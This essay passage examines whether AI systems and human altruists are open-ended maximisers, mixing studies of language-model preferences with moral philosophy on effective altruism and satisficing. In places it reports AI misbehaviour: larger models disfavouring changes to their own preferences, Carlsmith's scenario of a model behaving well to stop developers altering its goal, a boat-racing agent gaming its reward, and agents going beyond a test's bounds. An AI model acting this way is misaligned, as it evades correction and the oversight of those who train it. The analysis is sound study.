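where Φ uses the bell curve to convert the difference into a probability. For example, if x averages 1, y averages 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If both have the same average, it should choose each half the time.

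The larger the model, the better a function of this kind explained its answers. Circular preferences also became rarer as models grew. A model that answered by tossing a coin would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1%.

This is stronger evidence than as-if maximising would provide. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) notes that even a bottle cap behaves as if it had an objective, namely behaving like a bottle cap. We can't use that objective to predict anything new, whereas Mazeika's team fitted their functions to some of a model's answers and used them to predict others. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the exercise with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and questions about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted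 functions correctly predicted 94% of the remaining choices on average, and never less than 88%.

An expected utility maximiser must rank outcomes consistently and also value a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues tested the second requirement by asking the models about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was closer to this average. The same was true when the models had to judge the probabilities themselves, for example in questions about an election. This is some evidence that the models maximise expected utility in the constructivist sense, at least when they answer short questions.

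For a realist, the utilities also have to correspond to something inside the model. The researchers could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and their predictions were more accurate for larger models. This suggests that the activity contains information about the utilities, but not necessarily that the model uses that information to make decisions.

The tests provide less evidence about whether the models' preferences are complete. Mazeika's team treated greater decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an agent with complete preferences can often be indifferent, and an agent with incomplete preferences still has to answer "A" or "B". A better test would be to slightly improve one of two options between which a model seems undecided. If the model remained undecided, its preferences might be incomplete, like those of the person choosing between forestry and law.

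Critics also noticed that the order of the options sometimes affected a model's answer more than their content. Asking in both orders partly solves this problem, because a model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time and be recorded as indifferent. But if this happens often, many of the preferences must be weak. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found a similar mix of consistent and inconsistent choices. The models it tested scored between 0.957 and 1 on a measure of transitivity, where 1 means no circular preferences, but some strongly favoured one position when the options were nearly identical. The models also broke the rule that adding an option shouldn't change how an agent ranks the existing ones.

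### What the models say about power and the future

The answers Mazeika and colleagues collected also bear on whether more capable agents want more power. The researchers rated each outcome by how much power it would give an AI and compared these ratings with the models' utilities. Models moderately favoured power that didn't involve force, but larger models favoured it no more than smaller ones. Most of the larger models strongly disliked power that involved force, though a few capable ones did not.

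This counts a little against the idea that greater capability brings a greater desire for power. However, developers train models to give acceptable answers, and a model could learn to disapprove of seizing power without learning to avoid it. Larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their own preferences had changed greatly, as Omohundro would expect of agents that protect their goals. The researchers note that this doesn't mean present models actively resist such changes.

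When the researchers asked the models about different quantities of the same thing, such as lives saved, a logarithmic utility function often fitted the answers well. With this function, going from 10 to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. The function has no ceiling, so an agent with it could be an open-ended maximiser if it cared about little else and resources were easy to get. But the researchers did not test whether the models would keep collecting resources.

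To measure how much weight models give to the future, the researchers offered them a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum between one month and five years later. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. For example, suppose a reward n months away counts for 1/(1 + 0.1n) of its full value. A reward a year away then counts for about 45%, and one five years away for 14%. If the value had kept falling each year by the same proportion as in the first, the reward five years away would count for only 2%.

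Mazeika's team took this as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the future. But hyperbolic discounting also makes an agent change its plans. On the formula above, $1,100 in 62 months is worth more than $1,000 in 60 months, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. When the 60 months are up, $1,000 immediately is worth more than $1,100 in two months, so it takes the smaller sum. An agent like this would find it hard to stick to a long-term project. Preferences about money over five years are also weak evidence about goals that last for centuries.

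### From answers to actions

A model's answers to a questionnaire may not predict what it does. Mazeika's team partly addressed this by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, though the models still only had to state a choice. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is well above what we would expect if utility made no difference, but an agent that always maximised its utility would name that option every time.

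*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between the utilities that researchers infer from models' answers and how the models behave. According to *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman tried to improve models' performance by using the models' own preferences as an incentive, but this had no reliable effect. We would doubt a person who said she loved opera but wouldn't work an extra minute for a free ticket. The models may already have been doing as well as they could, though, in which case no incentive would have helped. *AI Revealed Preferences* also cites a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues, who looked at models' choices directly and found only moderate consistency.

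A model's preferences can also change with how it answers. In the original study, GPT-4o's quick answers implied that it valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States. One of the researchers later said that such exchange rates came much closer to equality when models reasoned before answering. He accepted that the models don't have a single utility function.

Consistency is also a problem when a model judges what someone else wants. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical estimates of a person's preferences, such as how much the person would pay for a flight, a flat or a hotel room. No single utility function could closely reproduce any model's estimates. The study didn't measure the models' own preferences, but an AI assistant that relied on such estimates could make inconsistent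 choices for its user.

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that this unevenness arises because language models absorb many partial values from human writing, and different requests bring out different ones. No single utility function could combine them. A model also could not compare every possible answer, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ answers of 500 words. It instead builds its answer a little at a time from likely continuations.

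Heylighen thinks a language model's overall goal doesn't determine every step it takes. If someone asks a model to design a factory that makes as many paperclips as possible, its answer will cover machinery and materials. He thinks it won't include turning people into paperclips, because almost nothing in the model's training data makes that a plausible next step. He concludes that the usual argument for instrumental convergence fails, since it depends on an agent with one overriding goal.

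Heylighen's account could explain why a model gives orderly answers to one kind of question and behaves differently elsewhere. His case against instrumental convergence is weaker. He says an agent could never list every obstacle to its goal, from hurricanes to termites, let alone plan for each. But people can't do this either, which is one reason they save money. A fund that can pay for any repair is most useful to a forest keeper who doesn't know what will go wrong. Developers also reward models for completing tasks, which could favour steps a human writer would never suggest.

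### Keeping a quantity within limits

Open-ended maximising is easier to recognise in tasks where an agent can take too much. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on such tasks. Each model attempted each task ten times, with 100 steps per attempt.

In the simplest of these tasks, the model had to keep one quantity close to a target, as a body keeps its temperature steady. At each step, the quantity rose or fell at random, and the model chose how much to add. Both models mostly succeeded. But when they had to manage two quantities, they sometimes began well and then pushed one far above its target, which was 100 for each quantity in GPT-4o mini's most extreme example.

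| Step | Added to A | Added to B | A compared with target | B compared with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 | +4 | +3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | −2 | +24 |
| 31 | 0 | 15 | +6 | +309 |
| 35 | 0 | 35 | +6 | +418 |
| 44 | 0 | 75 | +1 | +871 |
| 99 | 0 | 325 | −6 | +10,984 |

The model scored very badly on the reward it was given, which fell as B moved away from the target, even though its behaviour looks from the outside like open-ended maximising of B. It also kept A close to its target throughout, so it wasn't sacrificing everything else for B.

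In another task, more of both quantities, A and B, was always better, but each extra unit was worth less than the last, so the model should have divided its efforts. In one attempt, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a fairly even division, but from step 11 it put everything into A, and it finished with 1,076 of A and 154 of B. If, for illustration, its score was the square root of A plus the square root of B, it would have scored about 45, while an equal division of the same total would have scored nearly 50. The model was therefore not maximising expected utility, although its behaviour looked like open-ended maximising.

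The models took too much in some cases and too little in others. In a task about harvesting a renewable resource, Claude took so much that the resource grew back more slowly. GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its maximum and then harvested too little, repeating the amounts two, three and four in the same order. In the task with two useful quantities, a hint about balance improved the results but didn't eliminate the failures. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose their examples to illustrate types of failure and didn't report how often each occurred.

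They suggest several explanations. Training might lead models to treat more as better, or to simply add separate goals together. Models might also drift into strange states during long, repetitive tasks, or copy the pattern of their own recent moves. This last explanation seems plausible for the example in the table, where the additions to B rose in steps of five, because language models first learn to continue patterns.

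The models didn't need to see their earlier moves to do these tasks, so researchers could repeat the test with those moves hidden. If the runaway behaviour disappeared, copying would be the likely cause. If it continued, and the model also worked around obstacles to get more of B, the case for a maximising tendency would be much stronger.

### Whether current models settle for enough

Few current AI systems seem to behave like the planter who keeps inspecting her trees to remove the last doubt. A participant in an online discussion in February 2026 argued that present models are satisficers, because they finish a task without trying to become as certain as possible that they have succeeded. They stop even though developers train them to be helpful, which is a goal without an obvious end.

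Another participant replied that current models stop mainly because their abilities are limited. They lose track of what they are doing in long sessions and learn little from experience. A system with the same values and much greater abilities might behave as a maximiser. The participant added that the tendency to gather resources could appear quite suddenly as systems improve, in which case current models would be a poor guide to later ones.

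Both sides are talking about open-ended maximising. A model that stops could still be maximising expected utility, because developers may have trained it not to waste time or computing power, like the planter who makes one inspection and decides that a second isn't worth the money. It could also stop because it aims only for a good enough result, or because it can't do anything useful with more time. These explanations lead to different predictions about more capable systems.

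Researchers could test this by giving models of different abilities a task, a generous budget and an easy way to keep checking the result. If more capable models did much more checking, the reply would look right. If they all stopped once the work was good enough, the claim that they are satisficers would be more convincing, though it might not hold for systems far more capable than today's.

In August 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that agents in a limited test had gone far beyond its bounds. This does not by itself show open-ended maximising, because an agent with a modest goal can also ignore limits. The capped planter, for example, might trespass on a neighbour's land to plant her last hundred trees and then go home. To know whether the agents were maximising, we would need to know whether they would have stopped once they had achieved their goal.

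### How training could set a goal's horizon

Even if present models have only short-term goals, training could produce systems with longer ones. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might deceive their trainers to gain power, Joe Carlsmith defines an "episode" as the period in which an action's consequences can affect training. If developers reward a model only for the gold coins it collects in an hour, training puts no direct pressure on the model to care about coins it could collect next year.

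A model trained to get coins within an hour might also come to care about coins it could get later, because goals don't necessarily come with time limits. Someone with five minutes to solve a maths problem may still want to know the answer when the time is up. If the model never has a chance to give up coins now for coins later, "get coins this hour" and "get coins" lead to the same behaviour, so training rewards both goals equally.

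Now suppose the model can either collect ten coins or spend the hour building a machine that will collect a thousand next year. If it cares equally about coins whenever they are collected, it will build the machine and earn no reward, so training will make that choice less likely. Developers can deliberately offer such choices to discourage long-term goals. But Carlsmith warns that this may stop working once the model understands how training works. A model that wants coins for all time might collect the ten coins to prevent developers from changing its goal, and build the machine later.

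Training might even lengthen a goal's horizon. A model with a long-term goal may try hard to earn rewards so that training leaves the goal intact. If this improves its performance, training could favour the long-term goal. However, training changes a model in many tiny steps, and each step would probably have to improve performance. Carlsmith doubts that a tiny change to the brain of a man who wants to spend time with his family could make him devote himself to the distant future. But he doesn't rule out something similar in AI systems, because small changes to a system with so many adjustable parts can have surprising results.

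It is also unclear how a model would measure time. During training, it might learn to finish a task within a hundred clicks without learning how many minutes or days that should take. Carlsmith thinks this makes goals that outlast an episode somewhat more likely. But some goals concern only the action itself. A model whose goal is to give an honest answer may have no preference about what happens afterwards.

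A goal's horizon and its stopping point can come from different parts of training. A model that would still be working on an unsolved maths problem next week can stop when it has the answer. OpenAI once trained a program on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program went round in circles, kept hitting the same targets, and didn't finish the race. It kept collecting points as an open-ended maximiser would, although its horizon was only one game.

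Developers could also create large, long-term goals on purpose. Some people expect companies to build systems that anyone can tell to go into the world and make life as good as possible for humanity. To do this well, a system would need to plan over many years and keep looking for improvements. Its goal would be broad in scope and have no obvious end, even if everyone was happy with the results.

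## Whether wanting to help others means doing the most good

The instruction to make life as good as possible for humanity has no upper limit. Most people who want to help others aim for less than that, though many still hope to help on a large scale. Whether they have to be maximisers depends on how much of their own money and time they should give, how well they should use what they give, and whether a larger benefit counts for more than a smaller one. People often treat these as a single question, but a donor can answer each separately.

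Suppose a donor has £1,000 to spare, and two charities give identical glasses to people who can't afford them. The first charity spends £10 on each person it helps and the second spends £5, so the second can help twice as many people with the same donation.

| Gift | People the first charity would help | People the second charity would help |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | 10 | 20 |
| £1,000 | 100 | 200 |

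A donor who gives £100 to the second charity makes the best use of a small gift. A donor who gives £1,000 to the first is far more generous and helps five times as many people, but she could have helped twice as many by giving the same money to the second.

The donors may also disagree about how much better it is to help 200 people than 100. One might think it twice as good and another only slightly better, but both have a reason to prefer the second charity. Even a donor who thinks it twice as good might keep £900 for a holiday, or support the first charity because her cousin runs it.

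### Effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to find out which uses of money and time do the most good. Seventeen people chose the name in 2011 while founding the Centre for Effective Altruism, but they didn't define it. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) proposed a two-part definition. The first part is research into how to "maximize the good with a given unit of resources", and the second is using the results to try to improve the world. As a working assumption, MacAskill takes "the good" to mean wellbeing and counts everyone's wellbeing equally.

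A donor can do more good by giving more or by using her gifts better, and this definition requires her to maximise only the good done with what she gives. Someone who gives £100 to the better charity meets it, although £1,000 would help ten times as many people.

The philosopher Peter Singer had written that a fully ethical life involves doing the most good we can. MacAskill left any such duty out of his definition of effective altruism, partly so that people with different moral views could take part. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80% thought the definition shouldn't say how much people have to sacrifice. But many members do feel a duty. In a 2017 survey, 56.5% of respondents said effective altruism was more an obligation than an opportunity, and 37.7% said the opposite. The survey was open to anyone, so the sample may not be typical.

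There could also be a conditional duty, under which a donor needn't give anything but must choose the better charity if she does give. MacAskill left this duty out of the definition too, although he thought the case for leaving it out was weaker. He mentions someone who has already given away most of her money and now wants to give a little to a less effective charity that is dear to her. People disagree about whether she does anything wrong, and the definition doesn't settle it.

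The research part resembles expected utility maximising, with the good as the utility function, but only for a fixed budget. It isn't open-ended maximising, because the donor can spend the budget well and go home. The budget is a real limit for her because she has a life outside her giving. A foundation that exists only to help others has no private share to keep back, so everything it owns is already in the budget. An AI system with the same purpose would be in the same position. The definition doesn't tell either of them to seek more resources, but if they cared only about doing good, they would often have a reason to. (Holden Karnofsky, who once described effective altruism as doing as much good as possible with each dollar and hour, has since warned that maximising is risky.)

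### The case for maximising

Consequentialists judge acts by the value of their consequences. *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism* (2006) argues against the maximising version, which permits an act only if nothing else the agent could do would have better consequences. Of the four gifts in the table, this version permits only £1,000 to the second charity. If the donor has more money, she must keep giving until another pound would do more good if she kept it, for example to pay for her train to work.

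Someone who tries to do the most good is maximising expected utility if she judges acts by their likely consequences. Her utility function has to measure what is good for everyone. Her goal is also open-ended in practice, because she will probably never run out of people to help.

Utilitarianism is the best-known theory of this kind. *Types of Utilitarianism*, part of an online textbook, describes its core idea as wanting to improve everyone's wellbeing as much as possible. Suppose the donor stops after helping twenty people, though a twenty-first would benefit from glasses as much as the first did. If everyone's wellbeing counts equally, the donor can't justify stopping on the grounds that they have already helped twenty people.

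Many people think this asks too much. Slater, in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*, notes that on this view it would be wrong to see a film, buy shoes you don't need or go out for a drink if the time or money could do more good elsewhere. Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, recalls the philosopher David Sobel's reply that however much giving more hurts rich people, letting them keep their money hurts the poor far more. So if a moral theory is too demanding when it hurts people, a theory that lets the rich keep their money should be too demanding on the poor.

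Another objection is that some ways of doing good are wrong in themselves. A surgeon who secretly killed one patient to provide organs for five others might save a net four lives, but hardly anyone thinks he should kill the patient. Consequentialists can reply that such murders usually have terrible consequences. People who reject that reply could still maximise, but only among the acts that don't violate anyone's rights, much as a chess program looks for the best move among the legal ones.

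### Doing enough good

Common sense seems to require less than doing the most good. As the philosopher Turri points out, giving away half of what you own is better than giving 5%, but many people don't think morality requires it. In *Satisficing consequentialism*, Pettit and Slote (1984) discussed whether satisficing, Simon's idea of accepting what is good enough, could explain this. Slote argued that an act can be right if its consequences are good enough, even if the agent could have done better. He thought this fitted ordinary moral judgements better than maximising does.

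Hurka (2014), in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, distinguishes two meanings of "good enough". An outcome can be above an absolute level or reasonably close to the best available. If the absolute level is ten people helped, our donor can give £100 to the first charity and stop. But if she has to achieve 90% of the best result, she must help 180 people, which means giving at least £900 to the second charity. The comparative version would also make her give more whenever she became richer, so it is almost as demanding as maximising.

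Hurka finds the absolute version very attractive if what matters is something subjective, such as happiness, though he warns that a principle can suit one kind of value and not another. His version can also apply to the lives of the people we help rather than to the size of our contribution. A charity might aim for everyone on Earth to see well enough to read, and not care about improving anyone's eyesight beyond that. The task would be enormous, but the charity could finish it. Like the capped planter, it would then have no reason to do more, except perhaps to make sure it had succeeded.

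Pettit accepted that a consequentialist can have good, though not conclusive, reasons to follow a policy of satisficing. Without such a reason, he argued, the policy is irrational for anyone. This seems right about our donor. If comparing charities would take weeks, she can sensibly choose the first good one she finds. But if she already knows that the second charity is twice as effective, choosing the first doesn't save her any time.

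Bradley (2006) made a stronger objection in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*. He formulated several versions of the view and argued that they all permit an agent to prevent a better outcome by bringing about a worse one. Suppose helping 100 people is good enough, and the donor's bank is about to send her £1,000 to the second charity automatically. She cancels the payment and sends the money to the first charity. The money still helps 100 people, so her act is permissible on this view, even though it stopped 100 others from getting glasses and gained her nothing.

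The philosopher Tim Mulgan gave a more violent example. A runaway trolley is carrying ten people towards a cliff. You can stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or by shooting a bystander called Bob so that his body falls in the way. Shooting Bob achieves about 90% of the good that pushing the sandbag would, so if 90% is good enough, you may shoot him. A maximising consequentialist would at least require you to use the sandbag.

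A manager who ignores a better contract for trees may be the only one who loses by it. But when a satisficer aims to help others, someone else bears the loss, so she needs a better reason for accepting less.

### A limit on effort

Chappell thinks that a good reason for doing less is that doing more would be too hard. He therefore sets a threshold for effort, with no fixed level of good that an act has to reach. By effort he means willpower, such as it takes to get yourself to the gym, not the physical work of lifting weights. If U(A) is the good that act A does, e(A) is the willpower it takes and X is the most willpower that morality can demand, then A is permissible if and only if

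$$U(A)\ge U(B)\quad\text{for every available } B \text{ with } e(B)\le\max(X,e(A)).$$

So you must do the best you can with up to X willpower. If you choose to make a greater effort, you must do the best you can with that effort. Suppose X is 3 for our donor, and her options take the following amounts of willpower.

| Option | Willpower | People helped | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | 0 | 0 | No |
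| £100 to the first charity | 2 | 10 | No |
| £100 to the second charity | 2 | 20 | Yes |
| £1,000 to the first charity | 9 | 100 | No |
| £1,000 to the second charity | 9 | 200 | Yes |

This rule limits how much she has to give but requires her to use every gift as well as she can. It also makes it wrong to cancel the bank's payment for no reason, since leaving the payment alone takes no willpower and does more good.

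Chappell measures willpower instead of money because the same sacrifice can be harder or easier to make. He imagines someone who sets up a large donation while sleepwalking and wakes to find it scheduled. Letting the payment go through would cost her as much as deciding to make it, but would probably be much easier, so morality could more reasonably require it.

The limit also varies from person to person. For Chappell, X is the willpower someone must be prepared to use to show adequate concern for others. A selfish person has to try harder than a kind one to meet this standard, so selfishness doesn't lower the requirement. Chappell applies this limit only to what is permissible, meaning roughly what a person can do without deserving blame. He still thinks people have most reason to do whatever is best.

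The objection Chappell takes most seriously is that his rule seems to forbid hobbies. Training for a marathon, for example, takes willpower that a runner could use to help others. He replies that giving up all her projects for life might be extremely hard for her, even if giving up any one of them would be easy. He accepts that she should devote every effort to helping others if she could do so without finding it hard.

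Slater raises a different problem. Suppose morality demands no effort in some situation. One act would take 5 units of effort and do 10 units of good, while another would take slightly more effort and do 10,000 units of good. The rule permits the first act. It could also permit shooting Bob if that took slightly less effort than pushing the sandbag.

Chappell partly anticipated this. He wrote that the limit should depend on the situation, so that nobody is permitted to do only a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount. He could also say that anyone willing to shoot Bob to save a little effort lacks adequate concern for others, which would raise her limit. Slater argues that revisions of this sort either still permit terrible acts or make the view too demanding again. The danger of being too demanding seems real when people help on a large scale, because a little more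 effort can often help many more people. If the limit rises every time this happens, it may no longer protect the donor.

Chappell's rule can also seem too strict. In Slater's example, you take your mother to your favourite restaurant, although the two of you would be slightly happier in total at hers. You didn't have to take her out at all, but if both restaurants take the same effort, the rule forbids you to choose your favourite.

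Chappell's rule protects people from demands on their willpower, so an organisation or machine that finds nothing difficult would always have to do the most good it could. Similarly, a satisficer that stops searching only to save effort would become a maximiser if searching took no effort.

### Ranking acts without drawing a line

Every view so far that includes a duty to help separates permissible acts from wrong ones. On the scalar view, which the philosopher Alastair Norcross defends, acts are only better or worse than one another. Giving £1,000 to the second charity is the best of the donor's options, and giving £1,000 to the first is better than giving £100 to the second, but there is no further fact about which she is required to do.

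The scalar view needs no threshold, so it avoids making one gift permissible and another, a pound smaller, wrong. Case argues in *Rethinking Demandingness* that neither this view nor satisficing is less demanding than maximising, even though the scalar view contains no requirements. One reason to agree about the scalar view is that it ranks the donor's options exactly as a maximising consequentialist would. The twenty-first person's need gives her as strong a reason to help as it would under maximising, even though on the scalar view it isn't wrong to stop at twenty.

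Critics also complain that the scalar view gives people too little guidance. This matters particularly to someone designing an agent, because a ranking alone doesn't determine which option the agent takes. The designer could add a rule to take the highest-ranked option, the first acceptable one, or a random one from the top tenth. All three rules use the same ranking, but only the first would make the agent an expected utility maximiser.

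### Caring about scale

Richard Ngo has proposed scope-sensitive ethics as a looser alternative to utilitarianism. He thinks utilitarians are right to want more good things and fewer bad things, even far beyond their everyday lives, but he blames many of their problems on trying to turn this into a precise and complete guide to action. For example, a strict utilitarian might have to approve of killing everyone alive and replacing them with happier beings.

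Ngo tentatively defines a scope-sensitive person as someone who favours actions that can be expected to bring more of what is valuable in individual lives, such as happiness, or less of what is bad, such as suffering. On this definition, she also tends to favour an action much more strongly if it does much more of this. The word "tends" allows her to keep promises, care more about her family than about strangers and value things other than wellbeing, as long as these don't generally stop her from giving priority to much larger benefits.

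Our donor would be scope-sensitive if she strongly preferred helping 200 people to helping 20. If a third charity could help 202, she might still choose the one she knows, which helps 200. She would be neither an expected utility maximiser nor an open-ended maximiser, but she would usually make the same choice as a maximiser when one charity is a hundred times as effective as another.

Ngo distinguishes caring about scale in principle from caring about it in practice. Someone who follows the rule "try to save the world, if it's in danger", along with rules against lying and stealing, might reject utilitarianism but do almost everything a utilitarian would do on a large scale. *Near-Utilitarian Alternatives*, another chapter of the online textbook, also concludes that adding moral constraints to utilitarianism makes little practical difference. Rejecting aggregation, the practice of adding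 up benefits to different people, is likely to make a much bigger difference. Someone who thinks that no number of cured headaches could matter as much as one life won't choose a charity that cures headaches over one that saves lives, however many headaches it cures.

Aggregation therefore matters more to the third question than maximising does. Two donors who both insist on the best use of their money can still support very different charities if one adds up small benefits and the other doesn't.

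Ngo's proposal is vague, so it is easy to abuse. People could claim to care about scale but allow themselves so many exceptions that they never act on it. Ngo recognises this danger, but hopes that "scope-sensitive in practice" still describes a group of views that would greatly improve the world if people followed them. He thinks a more precise theory may not be possible. A large charity still needs some rough way to compare its programmes, but it could do this without assuming that every small difference in the result matters.

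### Wanting to make a difference oneself

People who want to help others often say they want to make a difference. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that this desire isn't always the same as wanting the world to be better. In one of their examples, a child is drowning in a pond and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah is better placed to help, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who saves the child.

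A more careful donor would compare what happens if she acts with what happens if she does nothing. But wanting this difference to be large can also be strange. In another example, Jon can join the rescue after a landslide. If the disaster is severe, his help will save six more people, and fourteen will still die. If it is mild, his help will save two people, and one will still die. Jon hopes it is severe, because he would then save more people. His hope does no harm, since he can't affect the landslide and will help either way.

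The desire to help can do harm when the results are uncertain. Mustafa has $1,000 to give to a charity that provides bednets against malaria or one that treats parasitic worms. He thinks the bednets do slightly more good on average, but each programme has a 50% chance of doing no good at all. If he divides the money, the chance that he achieves nothing might fall to 25%, so he may prefer to divide it, as a cautious investor would. But this makes only his own contribution safer, not necessarily the world as a whole.

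Greaves and colleagues show the conflict with a coin toss. Suppose the following numbers measure how good the world will be.

| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 30 |

A donor chooses between options A and B before a fair coin is tossed. Without her, the world would have 0 units of good on heads and 10 on tails. With A it would have 10 on heads and 20 on tails, and with B it would have 30 on heads and 10 on tails. Anyone who cares only about how good the world is should prefer B, since an even chance of 10 or 30 is better than an even chance of 10 or 20. But A adds 10 however the coin lands, while B adds 30 on heads and nothing on tails. If the donor's utility is the square root of the good she adds herself, her expected utility is about 3.2 from A and 2.7 from B, so she chooses A.

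With the same utility function, she would regard helping 400 people as only twice as good as helping 100. A donor who gives too little weight to scale, and counts only the people she helps herself, can therefore become too cautious. A satisficer could make the same mistake if her standard is to be certain of adding 10, since only A meets it.

The problem can get worse when several people act this way. Suppose Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does harm equal to half a life, or a risky one, which saves four lives or none. If both choose the risky project, exactly one will succeed. On the square-root rule, the safe project is worth about 1.2 to each of them and the risky one is worth 1, so both choose the safe one. Together they achieve the equivalent of three lives saved, when choosing the risky project would have saved four for certain.

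A donor who maximises the expected amount of good she adds avoids these mistakes, but Greaves and colleagues don't claim that benevolence requires maximising. A benevolent person can also be cautious about how good the world as a whole will be, which may give her more reason to help prevent catastrophes. They also don't claim that it is always wrong to want to make a difference oneself. This desire might, for example, be part of wanting a meaningful life.

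### Which parts of helping call for maximising

The views agree more about using gifts well than about how much to give.

| View | How much to give | How to use the gift | Weight of larger benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | No set amount | Look for the best use, with no duty to choose it | More, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally |
| Maximising utilitarianism | Whatever does the most good | The best use | In proportion |
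| Satisficing by outcome | Enough to meet the standard | Any use that meets the standard | Need not matter above the standard |
| Chappell's limit on effort | What the limit allows, or more by choice | The best use at that level of effort | More good is always better |
| Scalar utilitarianism | More is usually better, but no amount is required | Better uses are better, but none is required | In proportion |
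| Scope-sensitive ethics | No set amount | Usually a much better use over a much worse one | Roughly in proportion |

For a person with limited willpower and a life of her own, only maximising utilitarianism clearly requires open-ended maximising. On the other views, she can care about billions of strangers, look hard for the best way to help them and still stop. The case for stopping is weaker for an agent that never gets tired and wants nothing for itself. Chappell's rule would require such an agent to maximise. Under effective altruism's definition, it could devote everything it had to helping. It would need some other reason to stop, such as a goal it could complete, respect for other people's choices, or doubt about whether it understood what was good for them.

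## The risks of maximising when helping on a large scale

Even a tireless helper has a reason to hold back if it is unsure what is good for people. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, warned effective altruists in 2022 that maximising a quantity means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are really sure you have the right quantity. Effective altruists can't be sure, because they disagree about what makes the world better and can't reliably measure it. Karnofsky thought the movement had mostly avoided serious trouble because its members were reasonable people who cared about many things. He urged them to keep adding moderation and a mixture of values to its central idea.

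David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, disagreed with Karnofsky on two points. He didn't think effective altruism had to be about maximising, because only the research part of MacAskill's definition mentions it. He also thought maximising had already done damage, for example by pushing people towards a few careers. In 2014, some people who might have become computer science professors had probably taken well-paid jobs instead so they could donate more, and the movement later needed such professors. Manheim wanted helping others to become more like exercise, which most people think is worthwhile although few try to be champions. Specialists could still search for the best charities, as fund managers look for the best investments for savers.

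One reader answered that sending too many people into the same careers is a failure to maximise, because anyone trying to get the best overall result would spread them out. Another pointed out that people use "maximise" in two ways. Manheim was criticising those who find the best option according to one model and pursue it as hard as they can, which is a crude form of expected utility maximising. Others mean only that after you have saved a hundred lives, saving one more is just as important, which is closer to open-ended maximising. A donor can do either without the other, since she can feel that she has never done enough but still divide her money between several causes, or give only once but put her whole gift into whatever scores highest.

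### Pushing a goal too far

Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, gave reasons for caution in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He imagined a choice between saving one life, 99 lives and 100 lives. He said the important thing is to avoid saving only one. The difference between 99 and 100 is small, and in real life the options differ in other ways. For example, if saving the hundredth person meant breaking a serious promise, saving 99 might be better.

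Ord compared this with taking up running. At first, a runner's times, health and mood may all improve together. If she then cares only about her times, she will run out of easy improvements and may have to sacrifice her friendships or career for the last few seconds. A charity can make the same mistake. Suppose a charity that provides glasses is considering four changes. It counts only the extra people each change would help, but each may also do harm, which we can measure in the same units.

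| Change | Extra people helped | Harm the charity doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Use a cheaper supplier | 5,000 | 0 |
| Open clinics in the evening | 2,000 | 100 |
| Shorten each eye test | 500 | 400 |
| Exaggerate results to donors | 100 | 3,000 |

If the charity makes only the first two changes, its net gain is 6,900. Making all four helps 600 more people but reduces the net gain to 4,100. Exaggerating the results would be a mistake even if it did far less harm, because any harm above 100 would outweigh the benefit to the few extra people it helps.

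A charity that could see all the harm would make the first three changes and reject the fourth, and it would still be maximising expected utility. The problem is maximising a measure that leaves something out. People rarely know what their measure leaves out, so Ord suggests aiming to do most of the good you can, without insisting on the last few per cent.

A donor can follow Ord's advice and still search hard for an exceptional programme, as long as she doesn't sacrifice everything else to improve it slightly. Ord had studied data on 108 ways of improving health, mostly in poor countries. A typical one cost about $300 for each extra year of healthy life, but some were ten times as effective and a few a hundred times. A donor who stopped looking when she found a typical programme could miss 99% of the good she might have done.

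### Choosing the highest estimate

To find an exceptional programme, the donor has to rely on estimates, and the highest estimate is usually too high. Suppose she is comparing 100 programmes whose true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Each estimate equals the true value plus an independent error drawn from the same bell curve.

A project can rank first because it is very good or because its estimate is much too high. In this example, the two contribute equally on average. The estimates have a standard deviation of √2, and the highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The top estimate is therefore about 2.5 × √2, or 3.5, but the project's true value averages only half that, about 1.8.

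| Projects compared | Average estimate for the top project | Average true value of that project |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The donor should still choose the top project, since a random one would have an average value of 0. Comparing more projects also improves her choice, although it increases her disappointment. But she would be wrong to believe the top project's estimate. If the best-looking of 100 projects also did 2 units of harm elsewhere, she would think it well worth doing, but on average it would leave the world slightly worse off.

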